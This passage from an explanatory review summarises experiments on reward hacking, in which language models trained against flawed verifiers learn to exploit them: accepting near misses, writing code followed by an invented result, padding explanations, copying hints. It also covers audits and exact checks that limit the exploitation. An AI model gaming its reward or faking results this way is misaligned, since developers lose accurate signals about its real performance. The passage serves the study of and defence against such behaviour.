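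Plesner and colleagues also tested more realistic errors by replacing the test program with a judge, a language model that predicted which tests each solution would pass. The model being trained scored 48.7% before training. Its best score after training was 90.0% with real tests, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates.

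Egashira and colleagues took a checker that verified long sums exactly and added specific flaws to see which ones training would exploit. In one experiment, the flawed checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model wrote, and accuracy levelled off because a model that always gets the full reward has nothing left to learn from. When they narrowed the flaw to near misses on one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained model did worse, probably because it had learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

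Accuracy collapsed when a flaw in the verifier rewarded a habit associated with wrong answers. In one run, the verifier passed any solution that mentioned Python, and the model learned to write code followed by an invented result. A flaw that rewarded a harmless opening word only made accuracy level off, because the model could use the word and still solve the problem correctly.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for ways to predict before training whether a model would exploit its verifier. Their 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action by citing the features that led to the decision. A program could determine exactly which features mattered, which gave an exact measure of an explanation's quality. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine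 the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Its score from this verifier reached 0.940, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure instead raised quality to 0.871.

Before training, the researchers tested how often each verifier preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The verifier that ignored padding preferred the worse one 21% of the time. Another, which checked only whether the stated decision was right, did no better than chance, but the model did not exploit it. In 137 of the 150 training steps, every explanation had the right decision and earned full reward, so the model learned nothing. The test must therefore also measure whether a verifier tends to score too high or too low, and a short trial run must check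 whether it gives everything the same score.

In all ten further runs, which used other models and settings, training on the verifier that ignored padding gave lower quality than training on the exact measure, and the difference was clear in seven. The researchers couldn't explain why the size of the drop varied. Testing a verifier on prepared examples could reveal that it is dangerous without any training, but someone has to know the true quality of those examples.

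### Auditing with reference answers

A developer can't detect exploitation from the verifier's scores alone. Suppose a verifier accepts 900 of 1,000 solutions. The training records would be the same whether all 900 were correct or 300 were wrong, because they contain only the solutions and the verdicts. Moya and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that no method based on such records can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without sacrificing correct solutions. The same limit applies to penalties for moving away from the original model.

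Egashira and colleagues reduced the harm from a flawed checker by replacing it with an exact one at regular intervals. Where the flaw had only made accuracy level off, using the exact checker on one training step in ten mostly solved the problem. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept the habit that the flaw rewarded but learned to combine it with correct answers.

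Moya and colleagues instead audited individual solutions. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

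In another set of runs, the researchers checked some or all of the accepted answers against the ground truth and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely. They left out any part of the adjustment that would slow the growth in acceptance, so that correct answers could replace the errors. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

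The audits took little effort because a program could check every digit. When every problem has a reference answer, an answer checker can usually supply the reward directly. So audits are more useful when exact verdicts are available but too expensive to obtain for every solution, as with proofs that experts have to mark. In a run that accepted 100,000 solutions, auditing a quarter of them would still require 25,000 expert verdicts.
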